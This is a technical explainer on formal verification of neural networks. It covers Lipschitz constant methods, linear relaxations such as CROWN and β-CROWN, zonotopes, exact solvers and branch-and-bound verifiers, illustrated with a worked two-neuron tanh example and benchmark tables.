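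RecurJac took 10.5 seconds on one processor core to compute a local constant for the largest network tested, a ten-layer network for CIFAR-10 photographs. Fast-Lip, an earlier method without the recursion, took 2.4 seconds. For small regions, RecurJac's constants were sometimes orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's. As the region grew, RecurJac's constants rose towards a global value that was still orders of magnitude below the product of norms.

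The certified radii improved less. Zhang and colleagues took a four-layer digit classifier trained against pixel changes of up to 0.3 and calculated how far an image could change before the network might switch to the runner-up label. The average certified radius was 0.0735 with RecurJac and 0.0423 with Fast-Lip. The larger radius is still only about a quarter of the 0.3 used in training, which could reflect real weaknesses in the network as well as loose bounds.

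These radii also rely on a refinement that works with any local method. A smaller constant may hold near the centre than over the whole region, so one can compute constants for a series of growing regions and add up the change each constant allows across its ring. In the two-neuron network, the constant is 0.224 on [0.45, 0.55]. Using it for the inner half of the distance and 0.407 for the outer half lowers the bound from 0.340 to 0.331. Zhang and colleagues used 30 rings.

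Zhou and colleagues combine interval bounds on the gradient with outward rounding and prove that, for differentiable networks, their algorithm can approach the exact local Lipschitz constant as closely as desired. They acknowledge that it does not scale to large networks and see such validated methods as a way to check faster ones. Such checks are needed because CLEVER, a popular estimator based on sampled gradients, can be inaccurate even on small networks, according to work they cite.

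### LipSDP

LipSDP, Fazlyab and colleagues' method, analyzes all the neurons together. It replaces each activation with an inequality it must satisfy, then searches for the smallest L that follows from all the inequalities.

The two-neuron network is small enough to do this by hand. Let two inputs differ by u, and let v₁ and v₂ be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two neurons. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so v₁ lies between 0 and 2u, and v₂ between 0 and u. Hence v₁(2u − v₁) ≥ 0 and v₂(u − v₂) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by v₁ − v₂, and multiplying out confirms that

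4u² − (v₁ − v₂)² = 2v₁(2u − v₁) + 4v₂(u − v₂) + (2u − v₁ − v₂)² + 2v₂².

No term on the right can be negative, so |v₁ − v₂| ≤ 2|u|, and L = 2 is a global Lipschitz constant. The hard part is finding the multipliers 2 and 4. LipSDP finds them with a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which is the same as requiring a quadratic expression never to be negative. Solvers can find the global optimum of such problems.

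For this network the result is no better than LipLT's. Both miss the true value of 1 because they let the two slopes vary independently. Fazlyab and colleagues tried to capture the connection between neurons by adding an inequality for each pair in LipSDP-Network, their most accurate variant. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that this variant is unsound.

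Their counterexample also has one input and two tanh neurons. It computes tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which closely resembles a cosine between −π/2 and π/2 and has a steepest slope of nearly 1. The program nevertheless accepts any L above zero. A change in x shifts both neurons' inputs equally, and the inequality for the pair then forces their outputs to shift equally too, which would make the network constant. But the neurons are at different points on the tanh curve, where the slopes differ. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that this variant's bounds nearly matched a simple lower estimate of the true constant, but a bound that is too low can look tight in such a comparison.

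The corrected method uses one multiplier per neuron (LipSDP-Neuron) or one per layer (LipSDP-Layer), with no inequalities for pairs of neurons. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still takes its set of multipliers from the original, disproved lemma.

Even the sound variants are slow. LipSDP-Neuron took about 5 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. With 3,000 neurons, it took 735 seconds, about 140 times as long for six times as many neurons. For a network with 50,000 neurons in 500 layers, Fazlyab and colleagues bounded blocks of five layers separately and multiplied the results. This took 12 minutes but brought back some of the looseness of the product of norms. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the large matrix condition into smaller ones without losing any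 accuracy, which is possible because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still rates methods of this kind as much less scalable than the product of norms.

### Splitting the box with ReachLipBnB

Lipschitz bounds, like interval bounds, get tighter on smaller boxes, because ε shrinks. With the global constant of 3, splitting [0.4, 0.6] into six equal parts just fails to prove the running property, but seven parts are enough. ReachLipBnB, a verifier by Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), uses this. It computes the Lipschitz constant once, by solving a convex program before the search starts. Each new box then needs only one run of the network, at the box's centre c.

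That run gives a lower bound on the maximum, f(c), and an upper bound for the box, f(c) + Lε. Splitting the boxes with the largest upper bounds brings the two bounds closer together, and the search stops when their difference is below a chosen tolerance. ReachLipBnB is therefore complete up to that tolerance, though the number of boxes can grow exponentially, as it can with intervals.

The verifier also handles systems controlled by a neural network, such as a vehicle the network steers, by using the reachable set after one time step as the input set for the next. Each upper bound on a weighted sum of outputs confines the reachable set to one side of a line or plane, and several together enclose it. Any looseness in the enclosure would accumulate from step to step, so Entesari and colleagues align the enclosure with the set by running sample trajectories and applying principal component analysis,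 which finds the directions in which data vary most. The samples affect only the enclosure's shape, while the Lipschitz bounds guarantee that it contains the whole reachable set.

Whether an expensive constant pays off depends on the length of the search. Sharifi and Fazlyab compared three ways to compute Lipschitz constants inside their own verifier, which splits boxes in a similar way but also bounds second derivatives. The totals include the time spent on the constants:

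| System and method | Time for constants (seconds) | Total time (seconds) | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system, product of norms | 0.008 | 0.94 | 2,400 |
| Two-dimensional system, LipLT | 0.02 | 0.53 | 670 |
| Two-dimensional system, LipSDP | 0.8 | 1.36 | 630 |
| Six-dimensional quadrotor, product of norms | 0.06 | 711 | 1,670,000 |
| Six-dimensional quadrotor, LipLT | 0.16 | 375 | 930,000 |
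| Six-dimensional quadrotor, LipSDP | 7.4 | 181 | 460,000 |

Sharifi and Fazlyab emphasise that LipLT needs little computation, and it does give the shorter total time on the small system. On the quadrotor, however, computing the Lipschitz constant with LipSDP took seven seconds longer but halved the total time.

### Networks with a small constant by design

As with interval bounds, one can train the network to suit Lipschitz bounds. If a network has a guaranteed global constant of 0.5 and outputs 0.2995 at x = 0.5, that single run is enough to prove that its output stays below 0.35 on [0.4, 0.6]. The same constant applies to every other input, so certifying a new point takes very little computation.

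Fazlyab and colleagues found that training methods designed for robustness already lower the Lipschitz constant but don't guarantee any particular value. Pauli and colleagues enforce a limit chosen in advance. They keep two copies of the weights, one that fits the data and one that must satisfy the LipSDP condition, and training pulls the copies together. The guarantee holds for the second copy at every stage. They fix the multipliers to make the condition manageable, which also makes it stricter than necessary. Each round of training solves a semidefinite program. They note that the fit generally worsens as the limit gets lower.

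Later work has mainly tried to reduce the computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a loop transformation, as LipLT does, to rewrite the LipSDP condition in new variables that make it convex, so that training can enforce it directly. Another approach builds layers that satisfy the condition for any parameter values. Ordinary gradient-based training then works without a separate constraint, but the designer has to choose an architecture that provides the guarantee.

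## How do linear relaxations, exact solvers and branch and bound work?

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron's activation function with two straight lines, one above and one below, while interval bounds use two constants. The lines depend on the neuron's input, so if a later layer subtracts one neuron from another, whatever their inputs have in common can cancel.

### The lines above and below a neuron

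The lines only have to hold on the interval [l, u] of values z that the neuron can receive. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, a ReLU's graph is already a straight line there, so nothing is lost. Verifiers call a ReLU unstable if l < 0 < u. The lowest line above its graph joins the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. Using the slopes 0 and 1 together encloses the graph in a triangle, which is the tightest description of one ReLU that linear inequalities can give.

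Tanh bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On a positive interval, the chord between the two ends of the curve lies below it and any tangent lies above it. The reverse holds on a negative interval. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point to the right of zero. Zhang, Weng and colleagues find that point by binary search in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). The lower line starts at the right end and is tangent to the curve at a point to the left of zero. The same rules work for the sigmoid.

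### Backward substitution

CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, combines these lines into a bound for the whole network by working backwards. The output is a linear formula in the last hidden neurons. For an upper bound, CROWN replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line. The result is a linear formula in the values those neurons receive, which are themselves linear in the layer before. CROWN inserts these expressions, collects terms and repeats the step until only the network's inputs are left:

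f(x) ≤ A·x + c for every x in X.

On a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε in every direction, the right-hand side, A·x + c, is at most A·x₀ + c + ε(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|). The calculation uses an interval only at this step, after all the terms that can cancel have cancelled.

The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows the effect. Its interval bounds were too loose in the setting of the theorem of Mirman and colleagues. For x in [−r, r], both ReLUs are unstable with l = −r and u = r. Both have the coefficient −1, so a lower bound on f uses their upper lines, (x + r)/2 and (−x + r)/2. The x terms cancel and the lines sum to r, so f(x) ≥ 1 − r. This bound is exact, while intervals gave 1 − 2r. The bounds are also exact around the points −2 and 2, where neither ReLU is unstable. Linear relaxation therefore proves the right signs for every radius below 1, which plain intervals cannot do on any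 ReLU network.

In the running example, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) on [0.4, 0.6], both neurons receive positive values. With tangents at the midpoints, the four lines are:

tanh(2x) ≤ 0.76159 + 0.83995(x − 0.5) (tangent)

tanh(2x) ≥ 0.74885 + 0.84809(x − 0.5) (chord)

tanh(x) ≤ 0.46212 + 0.78645(x − 0.5) (tangent)

tanh(x) ≥ 0.45850 + 0.78550(x − 0.5) (chord).

The upper bound on f subtracts the chord of the second neuron from the tangent of the first, and the lower bound subtracts the tangent of the second from the chord of the first:

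0.28673 + 0.06164(x − 0.5) ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.30309 + 0.05445(x − 0.5).

The slopes of about 0.8 have almost cancelled. Inserting x = 0.4 on the left and x = 0.6 on the right gives the range [0.2806, 0.3085], so the property f(x) ≤ 0.35 holds with a margin of about 0.04. This range is 1.7 times as wide as the true one, while the range from interval bounds is twenty times as wide. The upper end exceeds the true maximum by 0.008.

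For deeper networks, CROWN needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw its lines. It computes them by treating each hidden neuron as an output and substituting backwards. For m layers of n neurons, the computation therefore grows like m²n³, compared with mn³ for a single ordinary backward pass. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. On a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified an average radius of 0.00997, compared with 0.00264 for Fast-Lip, the Lipschitz method that RecurJac later improved on. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the radii were 0.00169 for CROWN and 0.00008 for Fast-Lip.

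DeepPoly performs the same substitution. It stores two numbers and two linear formulas for each neuron (*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, 2025). *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes the substitution as a greedy, approximate way to solve a linear program and as the bottleneck of the analysis. DeepPoly is exact on affine layers and loses precision only at the activations. The loss depends on how tight l and u are (*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2020).

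Researchers generally regard DeepPoly and CROWN as equivalent on ReLU networks, but the two methods draw different lines for tanh and sigmoid. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, list how many of 100 digit images each method verifies. On a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly verifies 38 and CROWN 18. On one with nine layers, DeepPoly verifies 18 and CROWN 44. So no fixed rule for placing the lines is best for every network.

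### Letting the bound choose its own lines

CROWN sets the slope α of a ReLU's lower line to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the graph. The smallest area doesn't always give the best output bound, because the neuron's influence on the output also matters. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which improves the output bound by adjusting each α along the bound's gradient, much as training adjusts a network's weights. The bound is sound at every step, so the optimisation can stop at any time.

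For tanh, we can choose where the tangent touches the curve. In the running example, the upper bound has a remaining slope of 0.05445, which raises it from 0.3031 at the centre to 0.3085 at the edge. Moving the first neuron's tangent point from x = 0.5 to x ≈ 0.522 makes the tangent's slope equal to that of the second neuron's chord. The slopes then cancel, and the upper bound falls to 0.3037, only 0.003 above the true maximum. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, optimising the lines raised the number of verified images on the six-layer tanh network from 18 to 65.

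With l and u fixed, optimising all the α values gives the same bound for a ReLU network as a linear program built from the triangles. α-CROWN can find a tighter bound than that program because it can also optimise the slopes used to compute l and u for the hidden neurons, which the linear program keeps fixed. Unlike linear programming solvers, it also runs well on graphics processors.

### Zonotopes and star sets

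Zonotopes also keep track of dependence, but they do it by passing sets forwards through the network. A zonotope describes every neuron by a centre plus multiples of shared symbols e₁, e₂, …, each of which can take any value in [−1, 1]. Neurons whose formulas share a symbol depend on each other through it. Affine layers only add and scale these formulas, so this step is exact. The method approximates each activation with one linear formula and adds a new symbol for the error.

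In the running example the input is x = 0.5 + 0.1e₁. Enclosing each tanh between its chord and the parallel tangent gives

tanh(2x) = 0.75523 + 0.08481e₁ + 0.00638e₂

tanh(x) = 0.46031 + 0.07855e₁ + 0.00181e₃.

The difference is 0.29492 + 0.00626e₁ + 0.00638e₂ − 0.00181e₃. Its range is about [0.2805, 0.3094], slightly wider than CROWN's because each pair of lines has to be parallel. Intervals would have added the two coefficients of e₁, where the zonotope subtracts them. (Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the symbols, which can follow curves.)

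A star set uses the same kind of formula as a zonotope but allows any linear inequalities between the symbols, not just separate ranges. It can therefore represent a ReLU's triangle relaxation exactly. Cutting a star where a neuron's input changes sign gives two smaller stars, and the neuron's ReLU is linear on each. If a verifier cuts at every unstable ReLU, the resulting stars together form the exact reachable set. However, finding the largest value in a star requires solving a linear program, while for a zonotope it only requires adding up absolute values.

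Four current tools build on these sets, according to their teams' descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Two of them, CORA and PyRAT, use zonotopes. CORA propagates many zonotopes at once on a graphics processor and repeatedly narrows the set of inputs that could still be unsafe. PyRAT chooses among several kinds of zonotope depending on the problem.

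NNV and nnenum use star sets. NNV first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and computes the exact set only when these fail and the network allows it. If the property is false, the exact set lets NNV construct every input that violates it. NNV's newest option uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to scale to larger networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic, so the result is not an output bound in the sense used so far.

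### Exact solvers for ReLU networks

Relaxation can fail to prove a true property. Albarghouthi contrasts it with constraint-based verification, which encodes the network and the negation of the property as a system of constraints and uses a solver to search for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

The simplex algorithm, a standard method of linear programming, can handle the affine layers because they are linear equations, but it can't handle ReLUs directly. Reluplex therefore treats a ReLU's input z and output a as separate variables and at first doesn't require a = ReLU(z). When the simplex algorithm finds values that violate this equation, Reluplex corrects one of the two variables and continues. If the same ReLU needs repeated correction, Reluplex splits the problem into the case z ≥ 0 with a = z and the case z ≤ 0 with a = 0. A case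 whose linear constraints contradict each other contains no counterexample and needs no further search. Reluplex is designed to avoid splitting on most ReLUs. Its successor, Marabou, keeps the case split and adds other techniques. Both are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical search with a procedure for arithmetic.

Mixed-integer programming describes the same choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For an unstable ReLU, the constraints are

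a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a = z. If δ = 0, the first and third force a = 0. A general-purpose solver can then maximise the output exactly. It starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating δ from these relaxed constraints gives back the triangle. Because l and u appear in the constraints, tight bounds on the hidden neurons make the problem easier to solve. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses this encoding on smaller networks and gets l and u from α-CROWN.

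NeuralSAT adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. Suppose one neuron receives x and another receives x − 1, so the first can't be off while the second is on. A simple search would run into this contradiction again under every combination of the other neurons' states. A clause-learning solver records "the first is on or the second is off" as a new constraint, which excludes the contradiction from all later branches. It can record a similar constraint for any combination of states that it has ruled out. NeuralSAT uses relaxation to test whether a combination is still possible, so it doesn't depend on a slow exact check at each step.

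### Branch and bound

Branch and bound generalizes the case splitting that all these solvers use, and it works with any sound bound. To prove J(x) ≤ 0, the algorithm computes an upper bound U for the whole problem and stops if U ≤ 0. Otherwise, it runs the network on an input obtained from the bound computation to check whether that input is a real counterexample. If it isn't, the algorithm splits the problem into two subproblems and treats each the same way. The proof is complete once every subproblem has a bound of at most 0. At any point, the largest bound among the open and finished subproblems is a valid bound for the whole problem, so stopping early still gives a sound result.

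Splitting on inputs means cutting the input box, as ReluVal does. With linear relaxation this pays off faster than with intervals. The gap between a curve and its chord shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so halving the width should cut the gap to about a quarter. In the running example, with tangents at the midpoints, the excess over the true maximum is:

| Equal parts of [0.4, 0.6] | Intervals | Tangents and chords |
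|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.0004 |

Xu and colleagues think input splitting can't scale to images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and splitting the range of one changes the bounds little. A verifier can instead split on a neuron, separating the inputs that turn an unstable ReLU on from those that turn it off. One split removes all of that neuron's relaxation error, and the number of possible splits depends on the number of unstable ReLUs, not on the number of inputs. Many tools use both methods. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

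The order of the splits matters a great deal, but trying every neuron would take too long. BaBSR, a common rule, quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses such estimates to select the best few candidates, then computes actual bounds for them.

### Split constraints and β-CROWN

Splitting a neuron adds a condition such as z ≥ 0. CROWN can use this condition to make the ReLU linear on each side of the split, but it still maximises the final formula over the entire input box, including inputs that violate the condition.

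The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−r, r] shows what goes wrong. Its maximum is 1. When the first ReLU is on and the second is off, x ≥ 0 and the network equals 1 − x. Over the whole box, however, this formula reaches 1 + r at x = −r, which is outside the case. No neurons are left to split, so the search can't tighten this bound. Some cases, like the contradictory one that NeuralSAT would learn to avoid, contain no inputs at all, and CROWN can't detect this either. Xu and colleagues therefore used a linear programming solver to check for empty cases, but called it as rarely as possible.

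β-CROWN, presented by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, moves the condition into the formula. If x ≥ 0, adding βx with any β ≥ 0 can only increase the right-hand side, so

1 − x ≤ 1 − x + βx

is still a valid upper bound on this case. With β = 1 the x cancels and the bound is 1, which is exact. In general, each split neuron gets its own β, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and the substitution carries it back to the inputs. Gradient steps then optimise all the α and β together. As with α, every permitted value is sound.

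The β terms also let us detect contradictory conditions. If a case requires x < 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0, we may add β(−x) + β(x − 1), which equals −β. Increasing β then lowers the upper bound without limit, so the case must be empty. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks, and that with l and u fixed, β-CROWN's best bound equals that of the linear program with the same splits.

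Their comparison used 100 properties on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. For the network called Base, the averages were:

| Verifier | Method for bounding | Time (seconds) | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | mixed-integer solver | 2,850 | not given | 68% |
| BaBSR | linear programs | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast and Complete | α-CROWN, few linear programs | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
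| β-CROWN with FSB | α and β optimised | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

BaBSR needed over two seconds per subproblem, while β-CROWN needed less than a thousandth of a second. β-CROWN's advantage comes from examining 200 times as many subproblems, even though its individual bounds are rarely much better than those of a linear program. The exact ratios are unreliable because most of the other results came from each method's own authors and some from an earlier competition, on different hardware. The rule for choosing neurons also contributed, since β-CROWN took 226 seconds instead of 118 when it used BaBSR's rule.

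Branch and bound also works well when stopped early. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, CROWN alone verified 1 per cent of 200 images, while β-CROWN verified 70.5 per cent, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. A semidefinite relaxation, which is often tighter than a linear one, verified 43.4 per cent and took more than 20 hours per image. No sound verifier could exceed 76.5 per cent, because attacks succeeded on the remaining images.

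### Splitting smooth activations with GenBaB

A ReLU has a natural split point at zero because it is linear on each side, but tanh has no such point. GenBaB, the framework of Shi and colleagues, can split a neuron at any point p between its lower and upper input bounds, l and u. The neuron's input then lies in [l, p] in one subproblem and [p, u] in the other, and each subproblem gets new linear bounds on the activation. GenBaB uses multipliers like those of β-CROWN to include the split conditions when it propagates bounds through the network.

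The midpoint is often a poor choice for the split point p. Before verification starts, GenBaB takes each interval [l, u] on a fine grid and finds the p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines. Building this table takes about a minute for a tanh network, and it can be reused for every later property of that network. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the new output bound for each candidate. It recomputes only the lines directly after the split, then uses linear formulas saved from the first bound computation to write the bound in terms of the inputs.

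In the main experiment, Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various activations and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range. They discarded images that plain CROWN could already verify, and images for which an attack found a counterexample, and kept up to 100 of the rest per network. Each image had a time limit of 300 seconds. "Optimised lines" in the table means α,β-CROWN without any splitting:

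| Activation | Layers × neurons | Verified with optimised lines | Verified with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 4 × 500 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine | 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine | 4 × 500 | 4 | 22 |
| GeLU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GeLU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |

These figures exclude the easy images, so they isolate what splitting adds rather than give the networks' overall verification rates. On the small sine network, most of the gain came from the choice of neuron. Splitting at the midpoint with a rule adapted from BaBSR verified 9 images. Switching to GenBaB's own rule raised this to 56, and adding the table of split points raised it to 60. For GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the same three setups verified 64, 74 and 82 images, so the split points mattered more than they did on the sine network.

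The gains are close to zero on some networks that had no robust training. On the six-layer tanh network for digits, GenBaB verified the same 65 of 100 images as optimised lines alone. Attacks had ruled out only six, so 29 remained undecided. Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds in such cases are too loose for splitting to tighten them enough in the time allowed. GenBaB did better on a benchmark from power-grid control, where the constraints to verify contain sines, products and squares. An attack refuted one of its 23 properties, and GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting.

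Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that solvers may report incorrect proofs. A published extension of Marabou had reported verifying 96 of 100 images on a sigmoid network, but attacks found counterexamples for 8 of the 100. If both used the same settings, at least four of the 96 proofs are wrong.

### What completeness means for a smooth network

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because it can split every ReLU, and the remaining cases are then linear. Splitting a tanh gives two shorter curves, and there is always a gap between a curve and its linear bounds. Finer splits can make this gap arbitrarily small, but they can't remove it.

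If the true maximum of J is −0.01, the proof succeeds once the remaining error is below 0.01 everywhere, so a finite number of splits is enough. If the maximum is exactly 0, the property J(x) ≤ 0 is still true, but the search may continue forever. The verifier can therefore be complete only up to a chosen tolerance, as ReachLipBnB is.

Mixed-integer solvers also cannot represent tanh exactly, because an integer variable can choose between straight pieces and tanh has none. Enclosing tanh between two chains of straight pieces, one above and one below, and solving the resulting problem exactly gives a sound bound with a small error. If the encoding instead uses a single chain close to the curve, the solver finds the exact maximum of a different network, which proves nothing about the original unless the difference between the two is also bounded.

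### Recent improvements to the search

Ordinary branch and bound keeps or discards each subproblem as a whole. Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, also removes the parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the hidden neurons' intervals on what is left.

The running example illustrates why this helps. CROWN's upper bound of 0.3085 over the whole box is too high to prove the stricter limit f(x) ≤ 0.305. However, the upper line, 0.30309 + 0.05445(x − 0.5), stays below 0.305 for all x up to 0.535, so that part is proved. On the remaining piece, [0.535, 0.6], new tangents and chords give an upper bound of about 0.3015, which completes the proof without a further split. The Clip-and-Verify paper reports that the method can cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which serve as stability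 proofs for controllers. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that exclude parts of the relaxation no real input can reach.

Other work changes the order in which the search visits subproblems, which is usually the order in which they were created. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) introduces Oliva, which starts with the subproblems it ranks as most likely to contain a counterexample. The ranking depends on how far the bound misses the required value and how many splits have been made. Splits count because a failing bound is more likely to reflect a real counterexample when little relaxation is left. In the paper's small example, two subproblems miss the required bound by 2 and by 1.8. Oliva visits the one that misses by 2 first, finds a real counterexample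 there and needs two fewer visits than the usual order. A second version sometimes picks lower-ranked subproblems, especially early on, in case the ranking is misleading.

On 690 problems, Zhang and colleagues measured speed-ups from Oliva of up to 25 times for digits and up to 80 times for CIFAR-10. Oliva helps most when the property is false, because proving a true property requires the search to finish every subproblem, whatever the order.

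*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABRE, which extends branch and bound to properties that compare two runs of the same network. One example is global robustness, which requires that any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε produce outputs that differ by at most δ. SABRE splits on the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs, rather than on its value in either run. If a ReLU's input is larger by d in the first run, its output is larger by between 0 and d, so the split narrows the range but doesn't make the relation linear. SABRE is therefore incomplete even for ReLU networks. On 817 problems, it still solved more instances, and solved them faster, than methods that split individual neurons.

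## How do the gradient and a bound on the second derivative give a tighter output bound?

Linear relaxation encloses each neuron's curve between lines and then combines those lines. If the network's activations are smooth, we can instead approximate the whole network by its tangent at a single point and bound the error.

A Lipschitz bound has to use the steepest slope in the input set. For the two-neuron network on [0.4, 0.6], that slope is 0.262, although the slope at the centre is only 0.054. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient at the centre. If we can also bound how fast the gradient changes, the output bound can start from the slope at the centre instead of the steepest one.

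### Taylor's theorem and the remainder

Take a centre c, another input x in the same ball or box, and their difference δ = x − c. If f has continuous second derivatives, Taylor's theorem states that

f(x) = f(c) + ∇f(c)·δ + ½ δᵀ∇²f(c + θδ)δ

for some number θ between 0 and 1. The first two terms describe the tangent plane at c. The third is the remainder, in a form due to Lagrange. The equation is exact, but θ depends on x and we don't know its value.

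To get a bound, we replace the Hessian at the unknown point by its worst case over the whole input set. Let M be a number that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds in absolute value anywhere in the set. The remainder is then at most ½M‖δ‖², and for a ball of radius ε

f(x) ≤ f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖ε + ½Mε².

Computing the first term takes one run of the network. The second term is the most the tangent plane can rise within the ball, which happens in the direction of the gradient. The third is the most the function can bend upwards away from the plane. The second and third terms can reach their maximum at the same point, so adding them does not loosen the bound further. Sharifi and Fazlyab call this a first-order bound, because it uses the first derivative at c, and call the Lipschitz bound f(c) + Lε zeroth-order.

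For a box with half-widths r₁, …, rₙ, Entesari and Fazlyab give the bound as

f(c) + Σ rᵢ|∂f/∂xᵢ(c)| + ½M Σ rᵢ².

The last sum grows with the number of inputs. With 784 pixels and equal half-widths r, the remainder term is 392Mr², compared with ½Mr² for a single input.

### When the gradient beats the Lipschitz constant

The first-order bound is at least as good as the Lipschitz bound if ‖∇f(c)‖ε + ½Mε² ≤ Lε. Dividing by ε and rearranging gives

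ε ≤ 2(L − ‖∇f(c)‖)/M.

The Taylor bound is tighter than the Lipschitz bound within a radius of 2(L − ‖∇f(c)‖)/M around the centre c. The difference L − ‖∇f(c)‖ is how far the Lipschitz constant overstates the slope at c. It can't be negative, since L is at least as large as the gradient's length everywhere in the set. At a peak of the function, the gradient is zero and the radius is 2L/M, the largest it can be for given L and M. At the steepest point, L may equal the gradient's length, which makes the radius zero. A larger M shrinks the radius because the remainder outgrows the saving from the gradient closer to c.

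With L and M fixed, the first-order bound is therefore tighter than the Lipschitz bound on all sufficiently small boxes, unless the gradient's length at the centre equals L. If we instead compute the exact L for each box, L also approaches the gradient's length at the centre as the box shrinks. The first-order bound is then tighter only if M is at most about twice the rate at which the gradient's length grows with distance from the centre.

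### The Hessian of a network with one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer and a single output has the form f(x) = Σ vⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), plus a constant. Differentiating twice gives

∇²f(x) = Σ vⱼ σ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ.

Only σ″, the curvature of the activation, varies with x. For tanh, it always lies between −0.770 and 0.770. Within an input box, interval or CROWN bounds on each neuron's input usually give a narrower range. To bound the Hessian from above, we take the largest σ″ for each neuron with a positive output weight vⱼ and the smallest for each neuron with a negative one. The opposite choices bound it from below.

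In the running example, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), the formula becomes

f″(x) = 4 tanh″(2x) − tanh″(x).

On [0.4, 0.6], the curvature of the first neuron lies in [−0.742, −0.509] and that of the second in [−0.764, −0.650]. Interval arithmetic then gives

−2.970 + 0.650 ≤ f″(x) ≤ −2.034 + 0.764,

or about [−2.320, −1.270]. For once the dependency problem causes no error. Both terms of f″ are smallest at x = 0.4 and largest at x = 0.6, so each end of the interval combines values that really occur together.

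At the centre, f(0.5) = 0.2995 and f′(0.5) = 0.0535. If we use only the size of the second derivative, M = 2.320 and the upper bound is

0.2995 + 0.0535 · 0.1 + ½ · 2.320 · 0.1² ≈ 0.3164.

This proves f(x) ≤ 0.35 easily, but it allows the function to bend upwards when it actually bends downwards everywhere in the box. Using the sign as well, we get

f(x) ≤ 0.2995 + 0.0535δ − 0.635δ²,

which peaks at δ ≈ 0.042 with a value of 0.3006. The true maximum is 0.3003. The table shows how the bound depends on what we know about f″:

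| Bound on f″ used | Upper bound on f | Excess over the true maximum |
|---|---|---|
| at most 3.849 (valid for every x) | 0.3241 | 0.0238 |
| at most 2.320 (size only) | 0.3164 | 0.0161 |
| at most 0 (sign only) | 0.3048 | 0.0045 |
| at most −1.270 (size and sign) | 0.3006 | 0.0003 |

The first row uses only the global bound of 0.770 on the size of tanh's second derivative, multiplied by 4 + 1. This is enough to prove the property on the undivided box, which no global Lipschitz constant can do. It proves f(x) ≤ 0.35 within a distance of 0.149 from the centre, while the exact global Lipschitz constant of 1 proves it only within 0.051.

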